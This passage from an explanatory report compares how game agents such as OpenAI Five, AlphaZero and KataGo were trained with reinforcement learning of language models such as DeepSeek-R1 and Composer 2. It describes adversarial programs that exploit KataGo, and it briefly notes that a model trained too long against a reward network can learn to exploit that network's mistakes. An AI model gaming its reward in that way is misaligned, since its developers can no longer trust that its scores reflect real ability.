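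The league also used parallel copies differently from OpenAI Five. Each of the twelve agents learned from 16,000 simultaneous matches, about 192,000 in all, but the agents did not share weights. A main agent therefore could not copy what an exploiter had learned, and benefited only by losing to it and adapting.

### Skill per game

Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told PC Games Insider that a human player needs up to 20,000 hours to reach a professional level. That is about 2.3 years of play without breaks, or nearly seven years at eight hours a day.

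| Learner | Time on the clock | Amount of play |
|---|---|---|
| Human Dota professional | nearly 7 years | up to 2.3 years |
| OpenAI Five | 10 months | about 45,000 years |
| Rerun | 42 days | about 7,000 years |
| AlphaStar, early version | 14 days | up to 200 years per agent |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million games |

The row for Rerun is an estimate. On day 42, Rerun had a rating of 258, slightly above the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG, and had trained through about 54,000 versions. At 32 updates per version and 983,040 timesteps per update, that is roughly 7,000 years of play. Rerun is the fairer comparison because OpenAI Five spent much of its 45,000 years training while the setup was still unfinished, but Rerun's 42 days exclude the ten months in which the developers worked out that setup.

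The agents clearly learned faster than people in elapsed time, but far more slowly per game. Rerun needed about 3,000 times as much play as Brockman's professional, and OpenAI Five about 20,000 times as much. At 45 minutes a game, the professional would have played some 27,000 games and Rerun more than 80 million. A person who played ten games of chess a day for twenty years would play about one six-hundredth as many games as AlphaZero did. Some of AlphaZero's games took it beyond the level of any human player, but no plausible correction would close a gap of this size.

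The gap would be even wider without human help. The OpenAI team wrote a reward that counted intermediate successes, such as collecting resources, as well as winning. When they rewarded only the result, the agent still learned to beat the scripted bot consistently, but it needed much more play.

AlphaStar's early version compares better with humans than its final version, which practised more. No agent in the early league had played more than 200 years of StarCraft, which Vinyals, answering questions online with Silver, converted into about ten million ten-minute games. If a StarCraft professional needs as much practice as a Dota professional, that is only about 90 times the human amount. The final version's learners processed about 50,000 steps a second, using each step twice. If the steps were about 370 milliseconds apart, each agent played roughly 1,100 years in 44 days.

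Neither total includes the 971,000 recorded human games that each AlphaStar agent learned to imitate before it played any of its own. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. In a smaller experiment by Vinyals and colleagues, reinforcement learning without any human data reached a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 with full use of human data. The game's built-in Very Easy opponent scored 418.

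This result complicates the comparison with people, who never learn a game from scratch. A beginner at Dota already knows what a map is, expects enemies to be dangerous, can read item descriptions and can ask a friend for advice. Some of the human lead in skill per game therefore comes from earlier learning, but game counts alone don't measure how much.

Later research has narrowed the gap in simpler games. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), by Weirui Ye and colleagues, introduced EfficientZero, which learned each of 26 Atari games from about two hours of play. Its median score was 109% of that of a human tester who had also practised for about two hours. DQN, an earlier agent, had needed roughly 500 times as much play for similar scores. EfficientZero learns a model of how the game responds to its actions and searches ahead in that model, much as AlphaZero searches with the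 real rules. It can therefore learn many times from each recorded moment, whereas OpenAI Five learned more slowly when it used data more than once or twice.

In 2023 Max Schwarzer and colleagues reached roughly human scores from the same two hours of play with a different approach from EfficientZero's. Their agent, BBF, does no searching and relies on a larger network and many updates per step. EfficientZero V2 (2024) extended the original method to simulated robots and other control tasks. All these comparisons are with a person's first two hours at a fairly simple game, whereas most of the Dota agents' practice came well after the beginner stage. Rerun reached a rating of 210 after about 2,000 years of play and needed another 5,000 to gain the last 48 points.

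The agents therefore learned faster only in elapsed time, because they played many games at once. Fast decisions helped AlphaZero get through its games, but OpenAI Five surpassed professional players even though its training games ran at half speed. OpenAI acknowledged in 2019 that this much experience can be impractical to collect outside a game or simulation, and named reducing the amount needed as a next challenge for reinforcement learning.

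## Do game agents keep learning once they are in use?

AlphaZero and OpenAI Five learned continuously during training but not while playing outside opponents. AlphaZero always played its training games with the latest weights, but for the 2017 match against Stockfish, Silver and colleagues used an instance that had already finished training. Losing a game through a mistake would not have made that instance any less likely to repeat it. Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five trained only on games against itself and its own older versions. Its games against people, including the two against OG, therefore had no effect on its weights.

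Both agents could still adapt within a game. AlphaZero ran a new search before each move, and OpenAI Five's network kept a running memory of what it had observed. This resembles in-context learning in a language model, which also leaves the weights unchanged. These game agents therefore had one of the five digital advantages, learning without pause, only during training. The same is largely true of a released language model with frozen weights.

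### Ten months without starting over

OpenAI Five's training is still the best evidence that game agents keep learning, because the game changed while the agent was learning it. The run began on 30 June 2018. In August, the agent lost two games to top players at a tournament in Vancouver, according to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018). Eight months later, it beat the world champions. Between the two events, the agent trained through much more self-play, and OpenAI's engineers made a long series of changes.

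Some of the changes came from Valve, the maker of Dota 2, which released new versions of the game with new items, abilities and maps. Others came from the team, which gradually let the agent control more of the game and kept revising the network and the training process. Such changes can alter the number of inputs a network receives or the meaning of its outputs, and the usual response is to train a new network from random weights. That would have taken months each time, but the changes came about every two weeks.

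The team instead developed what it called surgery, a set of tools for transferring the old network's skill into a network of a different shape. In the simplest case the requirement is

π̂(o) = π(o) for every observation o

where π is the old policy and π̂ the new one. The new network has more weights, but at first it must choose actions with exactly the same probabilities as the old one.

Suppose that one unit in the old network computes y = 2x from its input x, and the next layer computes z = 3y. An input of 1 gives z = 6. To enlarge the network, the engineers add a second unit with a random incoming weight, say y′ = 0.7x, and set its outgoing weight to zero:

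z = 3y + 0 · y′ = 6

The output has not changed. Training can now change the outgoing weight from zero, because the size of its update depends on y′, which is 0.7. If the incoming weight were zero as well, y′ would be zero, neither weight would ever be updated, and the new unit would stay useless. The same method works for a new input, such as a timer showing when certain monsters will next appear. The engineers connect it with weights of zero, and training increases them if the information helps.

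In August 2018 the team doubled the size of the network's memory, raising the total from about 44 million weights to 157 million. The exact method did not work for this change because the memory feeds its output back into itself at every step, so the new units could not be kept separate from the old ones. The engineers instead gave the new weights small random values, choosing the largest that did not noticeably lower the agent's rating.

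Changes to the game itself needed more care. The team let the network decide when to use "buyback", which immediately returns a dead hero to the game for a price. The network was worse at this than the script that had made the decision before. Because every hero in the training games now misused buyback, the agent began to adapt its whole strategy to games played that way, and its overall skill fell. The team then introduced such changes gradually, raising the share of training games that included them from none to all, and backed off whenever the rating dropped.

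OpenAI performed more than twenty successful surgeries, along with many that failed. One successful surgery moved the agent to a new version of Dota eight days before the match against OG. A team of engineers decided when each surgery was needed and carried it out, so the agent depended on them to keep learning as the game changed.

The agent also had to retain what it already knew, which was the purpose of the 20% of training games that it played against older versions of itself. The system gave each old version i a quality score qᵢ and chose it with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^qᵢ. Whenever the current agent beat version i, the score fell by

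η / (N · pᵢ)

where N is the number of old versions and η is 0.01. A loss left the score unchanged. Dividing by pᵢ compensates for the fact that popular opponents play more often. Without it, a version could lose its place simply by being chosen a lot. With it, the average rate at which a score falls depends only on how often the current agent wins. Old versions that still cause trouble therefore stay in circulation, while one whose score has dropped five points below another's is about 150 times less likely to play.

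### What the second run showed

The team trained an agent called Rerun from scratch with the finished setup, without any surgery. Updating its weights took about 150 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second), compared with about 770 for OpenAI Five by the time it played OG. By the end of its training, Rerun was winning more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, and it was still improving when the team stopped it.

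The money spent on surgery was not wasted. Many features of Dota matter only at a high level of play, so the team had to experiment on a skilled agent to work out the setup that Rerun depended on. Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting training for two months after each of twenty major changes would have stretched the project from ten months to forty. They call this comparison naive, because in practice they would have made fewer changes.

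The original run had levelled off below Rerun, so more practice was apparently not going to close the gap. This is the more troubling result for anyone who wants a system to learn indefinitely. Berner and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but there are several candidates. The old network had spent much of its training on earlier rules. It also still received obsolete inputs, which surgery could not remove and the engineers had to hold at constant values. And it had been through ten months of experiments with its training settings, some of which the team later reversed. One run of each kind can't separate these explanations, but the comparison does show that preserving an agent's skill at every change is not enough to preserve its capacity to improve. OpenAI's tools preserved skill well, and the team named preserving the capacity to improve as a problem for future research.

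### Thousands of games against the public

From 18 to 21 April 2019, anyone could play OpenAI Five online in an event called Arena. OpenAI knew that its earlier one-against-one bot was vulnerable to exploits and wanted to find out whether the full team was too. The training run continued until 22 April, but OpenAI had disabled learning in the agent the public played, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*.

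OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. It lost 42 games, to 29 different teams. The win rate is slightly inflated because OpenAI counted as wins the 3,140 games that people abandoned, sometimes straight after choosing heroes. Without the abandoned games, the rate is 99.0%.

GamesBeat reports that one team beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row, nearly a quarter of all the human victories. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, the team won by consistently split-pushing, which means attacking buildings in different parts of the map at once instead of gathering for one big fight. Berner and colleagues describe OpenAI Five as relying heavily on large group battles, so the tactic plausibly kept it from playing the kind of game it was best at.

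The team that beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row is much more likely to have found a real weakness than to have won on skill alone. Skill explains some of the human wins, since most of the players who beat the agent held Dota's top rank. But a team exactly as good as OpenAI Five would win ten particular games in a row about once in a thousand tries, and the world champions had just lost to it twice. If the agent's weights were fixed, any weakness the team found in the first game would still have been there in the tenth. A human team that lost this way would probably have tried something else by the third or fourth game.

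Turning learning on might not have helped much either. GamesBeat reports that people's games against OpenAI Five totaled 10.7 years of play, about as much as self-play produced every 12 minutes. Both figures appear to count each player's time separately. OpenAI Five could make good use of each piece of data only about once, so a few dozen lost games would have had very little effect on its training. To correct the weakness quickly, the engineers would have had to train on those games far more heavily than usual or create many similar ones.

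### Beating superhuman Go programs

Arena relied on people to find weaknesses by chance. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested for them more systematically in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, training programs for the sole purpose of beating KataGo. KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code and weights, learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo's weights would be fixed, as those of released models commonly are.

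The attacking program starts with random weights and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learns only from its own moves, since the aim is to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a self-play program would use its own network for both sides. The attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but has no access to its weights. Training starts against an early version of KataGo and moves on to stronger ones as the attacker's win rate rises, because an untrained attacker would lose every game to the finished version.

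The first attack beat KataGo's network in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker got KataGo to pass while a few of the attacker's stones were still in KataGo's territory. Under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with, that territory did not count. After Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a hand-written rule against passing too early, this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

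They then trained a second attacker against the version with that rule, and it found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make it much stronger than any person. With ten million simulations, which take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of a sample of 50 games.

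The attacker is a weak Go player that loses to human amateurs. It trained with about 14% as much computing as KataGo, always against an opponent that could not adjust. People can use the trick too. One author, a Go expert, studied the recorded games and then won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically unbeatable.

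### How far retraining helped

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the retrained network was winning 94.1% of games against the original attacker without any search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, and it won all 50 test games with just 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the retrained networks, and it recovered by building the ring slightly differently.

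In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more of these positions. They also tried two defences of their own. The first was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

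| Version under attack | Attacker | KataGo-style simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no ring training | original | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| May 2023, retrained | original | 32 | 0% (50 games) |
| May 2023, retrained | retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, retrained further | retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, retrained further | retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
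| Transformer network | retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the attackers and the amount of search differ. Retraining did make attacks harder. For instance, the December 2023 network lost only 27% of games to its attacker when the network used 65,536 simulations, according to *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same research. But every defended version still lost often to a weak player using some variation on the ring. Tseng and colleagues also found a different exploit, in which KataGo needlessly gives the attacker two stones and loses a much larger fight as a result. An attacker using this exploit won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations, though the exploit worked less well against deeper search.

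A Go program that trained on its own defeats during use would probably stop losing to any one attacker fairly quickly. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo soon learned to beat each new attacker more than 95% of the time, and finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues propose defences that update the program while someone is trying to exploit it, but they did not test any.

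Such a program would still be vulnerable to the next variation. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computing and without access to the earlier rounds, beat it in 81% of games at 512 simulations. People find all the variations about equally easy to handle, because they understand that a ring of stones can be captured like any other group. The networks seem to have learned only particular rings. More frequent updates would shorten the time that each weakness can be exploited, but would not by themselves teach the networks that any ring can be captured.

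Self-play is a likely source of the problem. The transformer experiment makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that a program whose only opponent plays exactly as it does gains little from exploring such positions. They suggest training against a varied population, as AlphaStar's league did, but have not shown that this would remove the weakness. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites the attacks on KataGo as evidence that superhuman programs make basic errors. It also cites ELF OpenGo, which often mishandled ladders, a pattern of repeated threats that beginners learn early.

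### Skill that stays in one game

A technique called surgery let OpenAI Five keep its skill when Dota's maps and items changed, because most of the game stayed the same. The agent had trained with copies of itself controlling all five heroes, yet it could play alongside people without further training, which OpenAI said had surprised its team. It never learned the other 100 heroes in the game, although in early training a larger pool of heroes slowed its learning only modestly.

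AlphaZero transferred nothing from one game to another, because its separate networks for chess, shogi and Go each started from random weights. A chess player who takes up shogi already understands checkmate and the value of a well-timed sacrifice, but AlphaZero's shogi network had to learn both from scratch. The networks could not exchange weights directly because each had inputs and outputs built for its own board and moves. The same learning method worked for all three games, but each new game required another full round of training.

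## Which parts of game-agent training have language models adopted?

Compared with game agents, general language models might lack pooled experience of their own actions. They had fairly little of it until September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, with its weights and a detailed account of its training, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). That account was the turning point because it let other groups copy the method. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys the replications that soon followed, most of which used DeepSeek's training algorithm. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a later, peer-reviewed account of the same work.

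### Learning from the final answer

DeepSeek's clearest experiment was R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. The developers took a model that had only learned to predict text and trained it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without first showing it any worked examples of reasoning. The model earned 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a further reward for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format, but nobody graded the reasoning itself.

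R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 updates. Its answers became much longer, and it began to check its work and abandon failing approaches, although the reward covered only the result and the format.

As in Nim, the outcome reward does not show which steps helped. If a correct answer is 10,000 tokens long (tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes), training makes all of them more probable, including any in steps that did not help.

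For tasks without a checkable answer, the reward in the last stage of R1's training came from separate networks that scored how helpful or harmless an answer was. DeepSeek used these scores only for the final 400 of 1,700 updates, because longer training against such a network can teach a model to exploit the network's mistakes.

### Comparing attempts at the same problem

A reward of 1 does not show how surprising a success was. Success means little on a problem that the model always solves and a great deal on one that it usually fails. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), therefore has the model attempt each problem several times and compares every attempt with the rest. The advantage of attempt i is

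Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where r₁ to r_G are the rewards of the G attempts and std is their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around the mean. Training makes the tokens of an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

Suppose that the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The same calculation for other results gives:

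| Correct attempts out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean. Every advantage is then zero, and the group teaches the model nothing. (Training software adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation so that it never divides by zero.)

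The choice of problems therefore matters. DeepSeek used groups of 16 attempts per problem, and a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 16 about 85% of the time. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how an algorithm called DAPO discards problems that produce no correct attempt. This avoids wasted updates, but the model still learns nothing from the hardest problems. Self-play in a two-player game doesn't have this limitation, because every game that isn't a draw has a winner, however weak the players are.

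Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate small differences in reward. Cursor, which makes a code editor, dropped the division when it trained its coding model Composer 2, as the Cursor Research Team explains in *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor rewards brevity and good style as well as correctness, so correct attempts can earn slightly different rewards. Suppose all eight attempts are correct, but two earn 1.00 and six earn 0.99. With the division, their advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if the six had failed. Without it, they are +0.0075 and −0.0025, compared with +0.75 and −0.25 when six attempts fail.

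One false result can dominate a group in a similar way. If all eight attempts are wrong but a faulty test passes one of them, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes another coding model, reports cutting the rate of feedback errors in the model's test environments from about 16% to below 2%. If errors affect attempts independently, the share of eight-attempt groups with at least one error falls from about 75% to under 15%.

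### What replaced the value estimate

OpenAI Five's algorithm, PPO, also calculated an advantage, but it compared events with the network's own forecast, called a value estimate. If the forecast improved during a team fight, the actions in that fight received credit long before the game ended. GRPO uses the group's average instead of a forecast and gives every token in an attempt the same advantage.

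GRPO keeps PPO's limit on how far one batch of data may move the policy. Let ρ be a token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model generated it. For each token, training tries to increase

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. With a limit of about 20%, as in OpenAI Five, ε is 0.2, and a token with a positive advantage gains nothing more once its probability has risen by a fifth. In the first stage of R1's training, DeepSeek set ε to 10, so the limit applied only at 11 times the original probability. Guo and colleagues found that a low limit stops many tokens from contributing to learning, while a high one can make training unstable. GRPO also subtracts a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 updates.

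One reason to drop the value estimate was the extra computation and memory it required. AlphaZero's estimate was a second output of the same network, but a language model's usually comes from a separate network of about the same size. The estimate is also hard to learn, because the network has to predict from a partial answer whether the whole answer will be correct, and a reasoning model may later reverse its early conclusions.

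An experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that the forecasts were PPO's weakness. The setting λ controls how much PPO relies on forecasts made partway through an answer. At the common default of 0.95, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on math problems. At 1.0, PPO uses the actual result instead of those forecasts and keeps the value estimate only as a baseline. With that setting, it did nearly as well as GRPO.

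Some developers still use a learned value estimate. KAT-Coder-V2.5 was trained with a form of PPO whose value estimate uses hindsight. There is more reason to use a learned estimate on long coding tasks, because a group average cannot show which of several hundred actions affected the result. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* still lists credit assignment over long tasks among the problems that need more work.

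### Practice in simulated coding sessions

Language models now learn from many of their own actions in parallel, in the sense that R1-Zero's training produced 8,192 answers at a time. It produced about 5.3 million answers in all, roughly an eighth of the number of chess games that AlphaZero played, and used all of them to update one set of weights.

Composer 2 shows how far language-model training has moved toward OpenAI Five's. Cursor began with Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion weights, and trained it further on code before reinforcement learning. In each rollout, the model receives a request, such as fixing a bug, and a copy of a codebase on a virtual machine (a simulated computer). It can read and edit files, run commands, and search the code or the web. Cursor runs a duplicate of its servers so that these tools behave as they do for customers, but no live users take part.

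Rollouts are long. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, whose servers generated the rollouts, says a typical session takes around 50 turns and five to ten minutes, with harder tasks taking longer. Cursor's Lee Robinson gave larger figures for the first Composer in a talk, AI Engineer's *Building Cursor Composer*, where he described attempts that used hundreds of thousands to millions of tokens and made hundreds of tool calls.

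Sessions that long can be too much for a model to take in at once. Composer 2 therefore stops from time to time, writes a summary of its progress and continues from the summary. The final reward applies to the summaries as well as the actions, so training discourages summaries that lose important information.

Robinson also told AI Engineer that Cursor managed hundreds of thousands of virtual machines. If OpenAI counted each game once, OpenAI Five's training ran about 180,000 games at the same time, which is a similar scale. The comparison is rough because Cursor's customers use the same platform.

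| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's test of Kimi | 65.1 | 73.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Kimi's own developers' test | 73.0 | 73.7 |

The gain was largest on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions and runs on the same platform it used for training. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 barely improved on the score Kimi's developers reported. The scores reflect both reinforcement learning and the extra training on code, so they do not show how much each contributed.

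Composer 2, one of the best-documented examples of game-style training for a language model, comes from a team that was willing to give up some generality. Its research lead, Federico Cassano, told Sequoia Capital that the company cared only about software engineering inside Cursor and wanted to devote all of the model's capacity to it.

### Training while attempts are still running

R1 was only modestly better than DeepSeek's previous model at software engineering. Guo and colleagues explain that they did little reinforcement learning on such tasks because evaluating each attempt took so long. They proposed evaluating attempts asynchronously, so that training would not have to wait. OpenAI Five's training had worked this way, and Composer 2's does too.

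Dzhulgakov says that about half of the hardware is idle at any time if generation and training alternate. Running both continuously keeps all the machines busy, but it may reduce the quality of the updates by a few percent. It also makes attempts stale, because the weights change before an attempt is finished.

Even R1-Zero's training used slightly stale data. DeepSeek split each set of 8,192 answers into 16 batches and made one update with each, so the weights had changed 15 times by the time the last batch was used. OpenAI Five's versions were 32 updates apart, so by that measure R1-Zero's data were at most half a version old. By comparison, the delay that slowed OpenAI Five's learning was eight versions.

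Composer 2's weights change every five to fifteen minutes, so a typical session spans one or two updates. An hour-long session would span four to twelve. Cursor mainly tries to keep its training data from becoming stale, and has no fixed remedy for data that does. It sends new weights to the generating machines mid-session, so later tokens come from a newer version of the model. It also never trains on the same problem twice.

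OpenAI Five could train on a game before it ended, because unfinished play could be judged using intermediate rewards and a value estimate. Composer 2, which has no value estimate, must wait for the final reward. Longer tasks therefore make it harder for a system like this to keep its training data up to date.

Composer 2 has another source of mismatch, which would exist even if every attempt used the latest weights. Kimi K2.5 contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Tiny rounding differences can make the generating and training software choose different experts, and so assign different probabilities to the same token. Cursor's generating machines record which experts they used, and the training machines use the same ones, except for a few choices that the training software rates as implausible.

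Cursor distributed generation among clusters in the United States and Europe. The full weights take up about a terabyte, but each update changes so little that the compressed changes take up only a few gigabytes, according to *Composer 2 Technical Report*. When demand was low, Cursor also used hardware that normally served customers.

Cassano estimates that generation should need about a third as many graphics processors as training, or a quarter of the total, because computing an update takes about three times as much work as running the model once. The estimate is theoretical, assumes highly efficient software, and excludes the machines that run the coding environments. By comparison, OpenAI Five used about as much computing power to run the network as to update it.

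### From one game to thousands of tasks

A language model can practise many kinds of task with the same weights, whereas AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game. DeepSeek's training tasks for R1 included 26,000 math problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 software bugs to fix, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles.

Developers also write interactive environments as small programs with a common interface. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a word-guessing game. One function starts the game by choosing a secret word. Another takes a guess, returns a clue for each letter, and gives a reward of 1 if the guess is right. After six wrong guesses, the game ends with a reward of 0. A database, a web browser or a codebase can use the same interface, so one training system can handle them all.

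An earlier project, RLVE, built 400 such environments by hand, with adjustable difficulty. Major laboratories have considered spending more than a billion dollars a year on environments, according to press reports that Liu and colleagues cite. DeepLearning.AI reports in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* that Cursor used 25 times as many computer-generated tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. In one kind of task, the model must remove a feature from an application and clean up what is left, and a test checks that the application still works.

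Language models need large collections of problems partly because a problem stops being useful for training once the model solves it every time. All the attempts in its group are then right, so the advantages are zero. A game agent can keep learning from one game because its opponent improves along with it. Liu and colleagues argue that any fixed collection will eventually run out of useful problems. In SPADE, the model writes new environments for itself, which is a form of self-play.

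### Search as written reasoning

DeepSeek tried to train language models with a tree search like AlphaZero's. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers divided answers into parts, searched through possible continuations, and trained both the model and its value network on the results.

DeepSeek's attempt to use tree search failed for reasons that do not arise in chess. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, while a language model may choose among 100,000 tokens at every step. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could explore from each point, but the search could get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value network was also hard to train well enough to guide the search, so the two did not improve each other as they had in AlphaZero. DeepSeek says its failure does not prove the approach unworkable, and AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for formal mathematics, combines a language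 model with tree search.

R1 does a kind of search in its written reasoning, in which it may try an approach, notice an error and go back. On AIME 2024 it scored 79.8% with one attempt per problem. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that does not reason this way, scored 9.3%, and taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised that only to 13.4%. This suggests that many independent attempts are a poor substitute for reasoning that can correct itself, though the models also differ in other ways, so the gap can't be credited to backtracking alone.

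A newer approach trains a language model on the results of a game agent's searches. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained agents similar to MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero. MuZero learns a model of how moves change the game. At each position, an agent runs 50 simulations and records its chosen move, the alternatives, their estimated values and the likely continuations.

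A program then replays these lines of play under the real rules and discards any record it cannot reproduce. It turns the rest into text that explains the chosen move, compares it with an alternative and may include the opponent's reply. Other exercises test whether the language model understands the position, for instance by asking which squares are occupied or which moves are legal.

Molfetta and colleagues tried more than one way of teaching a language model from a game agent's explanations. In the simplest, the model learns to reproduce them. In another, the model writes its own analysis, and a frozen teacher model that is given the game agent's explanation provides target probabilities for each next token. The model then gets guidance on the mistakes it actually makes, which the explanations alone may not cover.

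The training raised the average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on six math benchmarks from 24.1 to 36.6, although the search records came only from board games. Its win rate in games not used in training rose from 15% to 45%. Gains varied from model to model, and a small model not yet trained to answer questions has plenty of room to improve. Still, the math result suggests that some of what the model learned from game search applies beyond games.

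The method uses only half of AlphaZero's loop. The language model learns from the search but doesn't guide it, so improving the model doesn't improve the search. The quality of the moves in its training data depends on the game agent, which stays fixed while the program collects the records.

### Starting from human text

The name R1-Zero recalls AlphaGo Zero, but R1-Zero started from a model trained on human text, not from random weights.

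This method would not work from a random start. If a model picks at random from 100,000 tokens, the chance that it writes a particular five-token answer is one in 10²⁵. Every group would contain only wrong answers, so learning would never begin. In Nim, by contrast, a random player often wins against another random player.

DeepSeek found that even some trained models were too weak a starting point. In early experiments, a model with 7 billion weights and another with 16 billion showed no meaningful improvement on AIME, while models with 32 billion or more improved substantially. But Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-weight model trained heavily on mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the standard version trained to follow instructions.

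Cursor tested the effect of prior knowledge more directly by giving three copies of a model different amounts of extra training on code, then putting each through the same reinforcement learning. The better a copy had become at predicting code, the more reward it earned afterwards. In this respect, language models are more like AlphaStar, which began by imitating human games, than like AlphaZero.

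A small model can also improve more by imitating a larger model than through its own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained one 32-billion-weight model by reinforcement learning and another of the same size to imitate 800,000 examples generated with R1, a larger model. The first scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, and the second scored 72.6%.

Because the training starts from a capable model, researchers disagree about whether it adds abilities or mainly makes existing ones reliable. If it only improved reliability, the average score should rise while the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds stays flat. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes steady gains in both, which is evidence against the view that training only improves reliability. However, a solution that appeared once in a million attempts before training and once in ten afterwards would also look like a new ability in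 this test.

### The traits compared

| Trait of game-agent training | Verdict for language models | Form it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from outcome reward | Adopted | Checked answers and tests, with learned scores for tasks that a program cannot check |
| Many parallel rollouts | Adopted | Thousands of answers or simulated coding sessions update one set of weights |
| Asynchronous generation and training | Adopted | Composer 2 receives new weights in the middle of a session |
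| Large collections of environments | Adopted in changed form | Many different tasks, where game agents had one game and improving opponents |
| Learned value estimate | Adopted in changed form | Usually a group average, though KAT-Coder-V2.5 still learns an estimate |
| Tree search | Mostly absent | Backtracking in written reasoning, or lessons from a separate game agent's search |
| Starting from nothing | Absent | Training begins with a model that has learned from human text |

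## Can language models improve by setting and solving their own problems?

A language model eventually stops learning from any fixed collection of problems, whereas AlphaZero played against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did. Several research groups have tried to give language models the same benefit by having them write problems as well as solve them. Many of these systems improve for a few rounds and then stall or get worse. The systems that improved for longest could check their work with something outside the model, such as a proof checker or a program interpreter.

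### What a game provides and a conversation does not

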